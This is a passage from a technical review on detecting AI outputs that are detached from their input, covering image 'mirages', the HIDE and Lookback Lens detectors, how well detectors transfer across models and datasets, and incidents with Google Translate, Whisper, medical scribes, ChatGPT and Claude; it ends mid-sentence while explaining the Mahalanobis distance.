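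When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans, heart traces and skin photographs that were not attached, it often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might report a cancer. The operator could prevent this particular failure by checking that every request includes an image.

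Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six visual benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% for individual benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from lucky guesses. Random guessing would correctly answer half of the yes-or-no questions in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%.

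The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. All its answers were detached from the X-rays, but the wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmark were enough to produce correct answers.

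This makes monitoring difficult, because a detached model can perform well as long as the questions remain familiar. Suppose doctors at an emergency clinic ask a model "Is there a fracture?" about each patient's images, and 80% of the patients have one. A model that always answers yes would be right 80% of the time. If the clinic then uses it to screen healthy athletes, of whom 5% have a fracture, its accuracy falls to 5%. The model ignored the images in both settings, so a monitor for rising detachment would raise no alarm. To catch the problem, the operator would have had to measure the model's dependence on the images before putting it into use.

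Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers to a type of question with and without the images. If the answers are much the same, the model is probably not using the images. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having access to the model's internals, so an operator could run it on a sample of real requests. In a companion study, the researchers built this kind of comparison into a system for interpreting heart images, and report that its mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of accuracy.

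The comparison is less reliable for a single answer. A model that examined the X-ray may still answer "pneumonia" both times because the question mentions fever and cough. Two different answers don't prove that it used the image, since many models choose their words partly at random. Asking the same question several times with the image would show how much the answers vary by chance. Substituting an unrelated image would help separate the effect of the right image from the effect of having any image at all.

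The wording of the test also affects scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most categories of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They conclude that models use hidden patterns in the questions when behaving as if an image were present, though the instruction to guess may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. For monitoring, removing the image without telling the model seems best, since it gets no such warning in ordinary use.

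Removing every question that a model can answer without the image biases a benchmark against that model. Asadi and colleagues filtered three benchmarks this way, dropping any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter had removed lucky guesses along with easy questions, so the remaining set had an unusually high share of questions whose wording misleads these models. Asadi and colleagues recommend using such scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

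### Predicting mirages from activations

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. They had models answer each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model's response without the image was that it could not answer. They discarded unclear cases.

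They also reworded each question four times, so that a classifier couldn't just learn which topics produce mirages. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question. They trained classifiers on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

Linear classifiers trained on these pairs scored 57% to 75% on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%. The activations therefore contained some extra information, but in two comparisons the advantage was only one to three percentage points.

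Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the classifier used the difference between the activations with and without the image. The labels may have made this task too easy, because a response counted as not mirage-like only if the model had declined to answer without the image. If the activations from the run without the image reflect that refusal, the classifier could predict the label from them without learning anything about how the model used the image. An operator who has already run the model twice could also just compare the two answers.

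Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages sometimes occur because the question contains clues to the answer, and sometimes because the model forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. To separate these causes, they measured how much the question changed the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average rose by 1.20 nats on a benchmark of college-level questions but fell by 0.41 nats on VQA-RAD, so clues in the wording do not seem to explain the VQA-RAD mirages. The researchers present the second cause as a hypothesis because they did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

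Neither of these vision studies measured whether mirages become more common as images become less familiar, so the speech results are better evidence of a link with distribution shift.

### Robots that act without the instruction

Robot control models usually receive a camera image and a written instruction, and they can neglect one while using the other. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with a phrase such as "do something". The model π0, with the paper's own steering method added, still completed 96% of the tasks in one group, 79% in another and 69% in a third, apparently because it could work out the task from the scene. It completed only 5% in the group where the same scene allows several goals. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 80% of tasks with altered instructions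 but only 56% with an altered camera view. One possible cause is that fewer than 2% of the instructions in the training sets were unique, according to an audit cited in *LangGap* (2026). A high success rate could hide this neglect until someone asked for a new task in a familiar room, so a removal test for a robot should withhold the instruction and the camera image separately.

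## Tests on language models that answer text prompts

A translation model's output should depend on the source text throughout. A general assistant has no equivalent source, because its prompt may contain a document, instructions, earlier messages or only a question, and much of what it writes should come from its training.

Suppose someone gives an assistant a mountain laboratory's manual, which states that water boils there at 93 °C, and asks for the boiling point in that laboratory. If the assistant answers 100 °C, it has ignored the manual. If someone instead asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and supplies no document, 100 °C is correct, even though the prompt doesn't contain that figure.

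The second answer should still depend on the question, but a wrong answer, such as 90 °C, would depend on it too. A detachment test for an assistant therefore has to specify which part of the prompt the answer should depend on, which is easiest when the user supplies a document.

Even then, researchers have to decide how strict to be. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) instructed some of their language-model judges to count a well-known fact as hallucinated if the document did not support it. By that rule, an assistant fails if it adds true and useful background. A refusal counts as faithful if the document lacks the answer.

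### HIDE: dependence between prompt and answer

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, propose a detector for both kinds of question. Their hypothesis is that a model's internal representation of a sound answer depends statistically on its representation of the prompt, and that this dependence weakens when the model hallucinates. HIDE measures it in four steps:

1. A program called KeyBERT selects up to 20 of the most representative tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer. If the answer is shorter than that, HIDE uses fewer tokens from both.
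2. HIDE takes the model's activations for these tokens from a middle layer.
3. It estimates the dependence between the two sets of activations.
4. It flags the answer if the estimate is below a threshold, which averaged 0.12 in the experiments.

The third step uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. HSIC converts each into a long list of features, $\phi(X)$ and $\psi(Y)$, and measures how far the features vary together:

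$$\text{HSIC}(X,Y) = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\otimes\psi(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)]\,\right\|^2_{\text{HS}}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every feature of one list by every feature of the other. The first term is the average of these products, and the second is what that average would be if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. The norm adds up the squared differences. With suitable features, HSIC is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

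Nobody has to compute the features, because a kernel function gives the similarity of two items directly. HIDE uses $k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $K$ contains the similarities between the $n$ prompt tokens and $L$ those between the $n$ answer tokens, both with zeros on the diagonal, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\text{Tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L\mathbf{1})}{n^2} - \frac{2}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top KL\,\mathbf{1}\right]$$

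where $\text{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Chatterjee and colleagues adapted this from a standard estimator that needs at least four tokens.

They tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Two of the question sets, RACE and SQuAD, supply a passage, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA test knowledge from training. The table averages their AUROCs over the six models, counting an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference:

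| Detector | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDE | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Energy score | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Perplexity carries the same information as sequence log-probability, and the energy score also measures the model's confidence. Both need only one answer, as HIDE does. Lexical similarity compares the words of five generated answers, and Eigenscore compares their activations. Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE had an average relative gain of about 29% over the best other single-answer method and 3% over the best five-answer method, and took about half the computing time of the five-answer method. But the other single-answer methods often did worse than guessing, so they were easy to beat.

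Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in HIDE. A one-token answer always scores zero, so HIDE flags "Greece" even when that answer is correct. They also expect an answer that repeats the prompt to look strongly dependent on it, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Does HIDE measure detachment or length?

HIDE's good results on Natural Questions are surprising, because wrong answers to general questions usually address the question. For example, when asked who played Solomon in *Little House on the Prairie*, Llama-3-8B wrongly named Jonathan Gilbert, but this answer was not detached from the question because he was a regular actor in the series.

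A simpler explanation is that HIDE measures the length of the answer. If all the similarities are close to 1, the three terms inside the brackets become $n(n-1)$, $(n-1)^2$ and $2(n-1)^2$, and the whole score reduces to $(n-1)/n^2$. It then depends only on the number of tokens selected. This formula reproduces all six scores that Chatterjee and colleagues give as examples, to within 0.001:

| Answer | Tokens | $(n-1)/n^2$ | HIDE score |
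|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence about people who are not citizens | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

A threshold of 0.12 would flag every answer with eight or more selected tokens and pass every answer with two to seven. HIDE flagged a correct answer to the question of who created the Chipmunks. The model named Bagdasarian, and the reference answer was David Seville, which was Bagdasarian's stage name. Bagdasarian's name is short, but the selected tokens include "album" and "Songbook", so the model evidently kept writing after it.

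Other results fit this explanation. HIDE's accuracy barely changed with the layer, or with values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$. A standard estimator, which removes the average similarity, never gave a value above $2.74 \times 10^{-11}$, so the similarities hardly varied and left almost no dependence to measure. HSIC also requires paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person, but prompt tokens and answer tokens have no natural pairing. Six examples can't prove that length explains all of HIDE's success, but comparing answers of equal length could show whether it does.

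Answer length can predict errors fairly well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, with GPT-4o mini judging the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and the length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Eigenscore, HIDE's main competitor, had correlations with length of 0.83 and 0.89, so it may partly measure length too.

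How researchers label answers can exaggerate the effect. Many use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Ledger", the answer "Heath Ledger" scores 0.67, but "The actor who played the Joker in The Dark Knight was Heath Ledger" scores 0.14, below the 0.5 threshold that Chatterjee and colleagues used for their ROUGE-L results. Their exact-match labels, used in the table above, are even stricter. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on one question set fell from 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o mini.

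If users began to ask for full sentences, a detector that mostly measures length would raise more alarms even if every answer was right.

### Attention to a supplied document

In most language models, unlike in those with cross-attention, the total attention given to a document can fall, because the prompt and the answer share it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this. For each attention head, they calculated

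$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

where $A(\text{context})$ is the average weight on a token of the supplied text and $A(\text{new})$ is the average on a token already generated. For example, if 300 context tokens share 0.6 of the attention and 20 new tokens share 0.4, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.09.

Chuang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to weight the ratios of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, using answers in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. After training on questions about documents, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 on new questions and 0.85 on news summaries. These tests used passages that were either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. The boundaries of such passages aren't known in live use, and when the researchers split the answers into eight-token pieces instead,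 the AUROC on summaries fell to 0.66. Even so, using the classifier to choose among candidate continuations reduced the number of unfaithful summaries from 510 to 414 out of 1,000.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists several successors to Lookback Lens that treat attention as a network of links between tokens. It wrongly describes Lookback Lens as needing no labelled data, when the classifier learned from GPT-4o's labels. The need for labels matters to an operator because labels from familiar material may not suit new material.

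### Moving a detector to other models and documents

Chuang and colleagues applied their classifier, trained on a smaller model, to Llama-2-13B without retraining the classifier, but they first had to fit a mapping between the two models' attention heads. On summaries, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained on Llama-2-13B.

Transfer between less similar models is harder because a head's position is a poor guide to its function. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in the same position was 0.04. Lookback Lens averaged 0.52, close to guessing, across six models not used to train it.

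Their replacement, LEMON, is a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. It averaged 0.69 on unseen models, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities alone. It still averaged 0.68 on questions without a document. Since those questions had no document to neglect, Bar-Shalom and colleagues seem to have built a general error detector.

Other results on transfer between models disagree. *CHORD* (2026) found that three trained detectors fell to near chance when moved between Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of about 8 billion parameters. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.81 on held-out models and 0.84 on familiar ones. But GPT-4 was among those models and its internals are not public, so this detector probably did not depend on the internals of the model that wrote the answer. The detector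 transferred less well between two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.74 in one direction and 0.63 in the other.

A change of documents is closer to the hidden shifts that an operator might face. Volodichev and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read answers from six sources and tested detectors based on its attention. In the table, they chose the settings for Lookback Lens and INTRYGUE on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts. RAUQ has no settings to choose:

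| Test material | Lookback Lens | INTRYGUE | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| CovidQA | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| PubMedQA | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| FinanceBench | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| DROP | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

This version of Lookback Lens averages at most ten heads instead of training a classifier on all of them, so the original might do better. Volodichev and colleagues conclude that INTRYGUE and RAUQ transfer because their accuracy depends little on the material used to set them up. But no method scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, and INTRYGUE did worse than guessing on DROP. A company that tested INTRYGUE on RAGTruth and then began to receive questions like those in FinanceBench would have a useless detector, and its scores might not reveal the problem.

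More varied training data may help. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes RAGLens, a detector whose ability to generalise depended on the diversity of its training data. It transferred better between summarisation and question answering than between either of them and turning structured data into text.

### Detectors that read another model's answer

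Some recent detectors take their signals from a second model that reads the document and the finished answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for linear classifiers on such a reader's activations. Length explains little of this result, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.66, and comparing only answers of similar length reduced the best classifier's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. Volodichev and colleagues also got good results from small readers, including one with 4 billion parameters that had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on three datasets.

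A reader can detect that an answer lacks support, but not whether the model that wrote it ignored the document. An assistant that misread a clause could write the same sentence as one that never used the clause, and the reader would give both the same score. Readers are useful for checking answers, but their success is not evidence that detachment leaves a trace in the model that wrote the answer.

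### Clues in the test questions

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on up to 12 models and found that much of the reported success comes from how the test sets are built. In four of the six sets it used, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording scored 0.98 without using any model's internals.

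In the other two sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the prompt does not contain the answers. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on activations scored about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels were near chance. But Volodichev and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of HaluBench's answers scored 0.84 before they filtered the data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked the wording in a different way and may have missed such clues, so even their positive result may partly come from the wording of the test set.

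On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This conflicts with the 0.88 that Volodichev and colleagues report for Lookback Lens. The results may differ because Lookback Lens was not among the 22 methods, or because Volodichev and colleagues used only RAGTruth's question-answering part. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also averaged activations over whole responses, which could hide a short unsupported passage in a long answer. Neither study tests these explanations.

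### Fabrication, degenerate text and repetition

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, and asked models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families for 25 answers to each question. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, fabricated or a repetition.

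Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones fabricated more. Longer training and instruction tuning also generally shifted models from repetition toward fabrication. Ivgi and colleagues place degenerate text, which follows a pattern or rephrases earlier sentences without copying them exactly, between repetition and fabrication.

The same order appeared in reverse within a single output. Pythia-12B almost always began with correct items, then fabricated some, then repeated itself. Ivgi and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty, although position in the list and uncertainty increase together in this experiment. Sampling more randomly reduced repetition but increased fabrication.

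They also asked about invented people, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers, while larger ones fabricated more than 30%. The smaller models repeated themselves more, and none of the models declined to answer. This behaviour depends on training, since finetuning can make "I don't know" the default answer to unfamiliar questions.

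These results complicate monitoring. When a model repeats one colour in a list, it is drawing on its own earlier words, and simple software can catch the repetition. But a list of plausible, false colours still depends on the question, so a test for dependence on the prompt may not flag it. If an operator replaced a small model with a larger one, repetition alarms could become less frequent while fabrications became more frequent. Ivgi and colleagues tested only knowledge from training, so the order of these failures might differ when a model works from a document.

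### Errors and distribution shift

Most of these studies measure whether a detector can find wrong or unsupported answers in standard question sets. They rarely establish whether the questions are unfamiliar to the model, and many developers do not publish their training data. A model can get a familiar question wrong, for example by confusing two actors in a well-known series, and it can answer correctly from a kind of document it has never seen.

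The transfer tests don't fill this gap. Volodichev and colleagues tested their detectors on financial questions without having chosen the detectors' settings for that material, but Qwen3-8B may have seen plenty of financial text in training. The invented names used by Ivgi and colleagues come closer to a known shift, because a model can't have learned facts about people who don't exist. But their main comparison was between models, not between familiar and unfamiliar names for the same model.

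A more direct test would use a model whose training data is public. Researchers could ask it the same types of question about two sets of documents of similar length and difficulty, one of a kind common in the training data and one of a kind absent from it. For each set, they could then measure how often the detector raised an alarm and how often the model answered incorrectly.

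## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers chose the inputs in the experiments so far and knew what to look for, but in live use someone first has to notice that the output is wrong. Four well-documented failures show how this happened. In two of them, the fault was in the software that ran the model, not in the input. No operator is known to have been running a detachment detector at the time, so any claim about whether one would have raised an alarm is inferred from the earlier experiments.

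### Google Translate, 2018

In the summer of 2018, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, typed "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and asked for a translation from Maori into English. It returned a passage about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of the syllable "ag", entered as Somali, produced phrases such as "sons of Gershon" and measurements in cubits.

Reddit users noticed that Google Translate was turning gibberish into religious prophecies. *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) dates the discovery to the weeks before the article, but the system may have been capable of such outputs for years. Google had switched to neural translation several years earlier, so it was the input that was new, and people were making it up for amusement. When Motherboard sent Google an example, that translation disappeared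 from the service.

A Google spokesperson said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output. Alexander Rush, a translation researcher at Harvard, told Motherboard that almost all the training examples look like human language, so the model learns to produce fluent text. If the input is very different from those examples, he explained, the output will still be fluent but may have no connection to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, and that Google may have used the Bible to fill the gap. Several of the Somali outputs resembled verses from Exodus and Numbers, but Google declined to say whether it had trained on religious texts. Both explanations are consistent with the later theory that a model falls back on what was common in its training data, though neither researcher had access to the model.

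A detector based on source dependence would probably have flagged these passages, because a Bible verse is about as probable without "dog dog dog" as with it. Sequence log-probability might have missed them, since the rest of a memorised verse is easy to predict once the model has begun it. An operator could have caught this case without either signal, using a much simpler program that looks for one word repeated 19 times.

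### Whisper, 2023

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that Whisper sometimes transcribed a sentence accurately and then added others that nobody had spoken. After one speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", the transcript continued "Thank you for watching!" Another speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

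The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Only researchers can use the collection, so OpenAI probably did not train Whisper on it. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, and ran each segment through OpenAI's service twice, in April and May 2023. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

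Over the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful: 19% described violence, sex or stereotypes, 13% contained false names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by directing readers to a website.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. When the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background, the figures were 1.8% and 1.1%. They suspected that pauses contributed to the difference. Pauses would give Whisper the kind of input that produced stock phrases in Barański and colleagues' tests. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by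 about 28%, so pauses probably explain only part of the gap.

Outside researchers first measured the problem about seven months after Whisper's release in September 2022. In December 2023, after an update, they retested the 187 segments whose transcripts had contained invented text and found inventions in only 12. Inventions vary from run to run, so some segments might have had none even without the update. But 125 had failed in both earlier runs, so chance can't explain most of the improvement.

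The audit used a kind of detachment detector. Like the dropout method for translation, it assumed that invented text changes when the model runs again. A live system could also compare two transcripts, but it would have no human transcript to help narrow the search. A single score averaged over the whole segment would be weaker, because the accurate opening would partly mask the invented ending.

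Recent fixes don't fully address such mixed segments. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared Whisper's decoder activations on non-speech clips that it transcribed with those on non-speech clips that it correctly left blank. They removed the main directions in which the activations differed whenever Whisper assigned some probability to there being no speech. The average hallucination rate on clips without speech fell from 31% to 4%, but the modified Whisper rejected 0.4% to 10% of audiobook passages as silence, depending on the model and test set. They did not test hesitant speech with long pauses, where rejecting a segment could erase words the speaker said.

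Even with a good detector, an operator would have been unlikely to notice the change in speakers. With the 90% recall and 5% false alarm rate used earlier, the detector would raise about 60 alarms per 1,000 segments from the control group and 64 per 1,000 from speakers with aphasia.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a second audit by the same group, shows this limitation more clearly. It compared six commercial services on AphasiaBank recordings, using transcripts from October 2023. All six made more errors on speakers with aphasia, with word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher than for the control group, but the researchers found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. A detachment detector would have found little or nothing in the other five services' transcripts, despite their higher error rates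 on speakers with aphasia.

Whisper's invented text was also concentrated among speakers with aphasia in this audit, with 53 of the 56 confirmed cases. These cases made up 1.2% of their segments, compared with 0.2% for the control group. Both rates are minimums, because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand.

### Transcription in hospitals

Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains.

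Nabla deletes the original audio for what it calls data safety reasons. Without the recording, nobody can check later whether a sentence in the notes depended on anything the patient said, so a detector would have to run during the visit or soon afterwards. Nabla had fine-tuned its tool on medical language and required clinicians to approve the notes, so the rate from the audit may not apply to Nabla's tool.

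Some of the rates that Burke and Schellmann collected from other users look far higher than the audit's. One researcher found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. Even if each sentence had only an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, about 80% of 160-sentence transcripts would contain at least one.

More recent tests in Ontario covered 20 AI scribes, which turn consultations into medical notes. The province's auditor general reported that nine scribes fabricated information or suggested treatment steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests, and that 12 recorded the wrong drug (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). The tests used two simulated consultations (Ars Technica, *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026), so they show that these failures occur but can't give a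 reliable rate for each product. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), accuracy carried limited weight when the province evaluated vendors.

These failures can't be attributed to Whisper, or even to transcription in general, because a scribe also summarises the conversation, and an invented blood test could enter at that step. A detector that monitored only the speech model would miss an error introduced there.

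The software that runs a speech model can affect its output as much as the audio does. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, lacks the settings that Whisper's own software uses to reject doubtful passages. A company that moved Whisper to vLLM could therefore get more invented text from the same model and recordings.

### ChatGPT, February 2024

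On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical replies. Many of these were not fluent, unlike a detached translation. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes them to an optimisation introduced that day. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic returned wrong results. The model then selected slightly wrong numbers to represent its next tokens, so the resulting word sequences made no sense.

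Users posted screenshots of the problem, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI announced an investigation that evening, said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and restored normal service within a day. Examining the users' questions would not have revealed the problem, because the questions had not changed.

Monitoring sequence log-probability might have caught the fault. If the model's probabilities were right but the system selected the wrong tokens, those tokens would have had very low probabilities. But if the faulty arithmetic corrupted the probabilities themselves, the recorded values could have looked normal, and the operator would have had to rescore the replies on unaffected hardware.

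### Claude, August and September 2025

The faults in Anthropic's Claude models were harder to recognise. Some users received English replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors, while others just found the answers worse than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

| Fault | Effect | Duration |
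|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer prompts | Lower quality in some Sonnet 4 replies | August 5 to September 4, with the full repair taking until September 18 |
| Wrong configuration of some servers | High probability for tokens that should be rare, including foreign characters | August 25 to September 2 at the latest |
| Error in the software that compiles code for Google's TPU chips | Most probable token sometimes missing from the choices | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5, and September 12 for Opus 3 |

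The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The third bug had been present for months, hidden by a workaround that engineers removed in August.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits their reports with helping to isolate the bugs. However, such reports are a noisy signal. Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

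Anthropic's own tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change to the servers.

A detachment detector would probably have helped with only some of these bugs. The second bug gave foreign characters a high probability in English replies. Those characters were unrelated to the prompt, but a check based on the faulty server's own confidence score would have missed them. A check for unexpected characters would have been more reliable, and Anthropic added one to its deployment process.

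The third bug could have lowered sequence log-probability slightly. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.2. If the bug removes "blue" from the choices, the model will probably write "grey", which is less likely but still relevant. No single reply would look detached, though the average log-probability over millions of replies might fall. The first bug could also have made some replies worse while they still addressed the prompt, and a detachment detector would have missed those.

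Both companies' incidents show that output unrelated to the input can reveal a hidden change that no examination of the input would find. To catch such changes, Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. If the test questions stay the same, a sudden drop in scores suggests that the cause is the system rather than its input.

### Outputs that nobody reports

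Case reports are biased toward strange outputs, because a religious prophecy or a Thai character in an English reply stands out even to a reader who can't check it against the source. Reddit users might never have noticed the problem in Google Translate if its model had produced text like hotel reviews instead of scripture. The same systems can also produce detached outputs that look ordinary. When someone typed "why are the translations so weird" into Google Translate with the spaces in the wrong places and labelled it as Somali, the translation, according to Motherboard, was "It is a great way to make it so much better."

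Automatic searches can have a similar bias. Zolkepli searched collections of recordings for two obvious signs of failure: a token repeated at least six times in a row, and words transcribed where a separate program detected no speech. The search flagged 55% of clips from YouTube audio but only 0.4% of clips from conference calls. It would usually miss a plausible invented sentence in the middle of a real conversation, which would show neither sign.

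Koenecke and colleagues reduced this bias by using human transcripts, which let them find dull inventions as well as alarming ones. Their count is probably still too low, because it excludes transcripts in the wrong language, some of which were invented, and inventions that were identical in both runs.

Incident reports also leave out changes that caused no visible trouble, so they can't show how often a hidden change leads to detached output. To estimate that, an operator would have to keep the sources and check a random sample of ordinary outputs against them, before and after known changes.

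## Comparison with detectors of unfamiliar input, and what an alarm shows

A detachment detector can reveal a shift only through its effect on the output. An operator could instead measure how much each input differs from the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and have developed it mostly for classifiers. Such a detector can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, but it may also raise one for text that the model handles well.

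### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, built an unfamiliar-input detector for models that translate or summarise. It uses numbers that the model computes anyway and works in four steps:

1. The encoder processes a sample of training inputs. For each input, the detector averages the encoder's final lists of numbers over all the tokens. The result is one list per input, called its embedding.
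2. The detector calculates the mean $\mu$ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction.
3. It does the same for a broad "background" collection of text from the web.
4. It measures how far a new input's embedding $z$ is from each collection and subtracts the second distance from the first.

The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the collection varies little in that direction:

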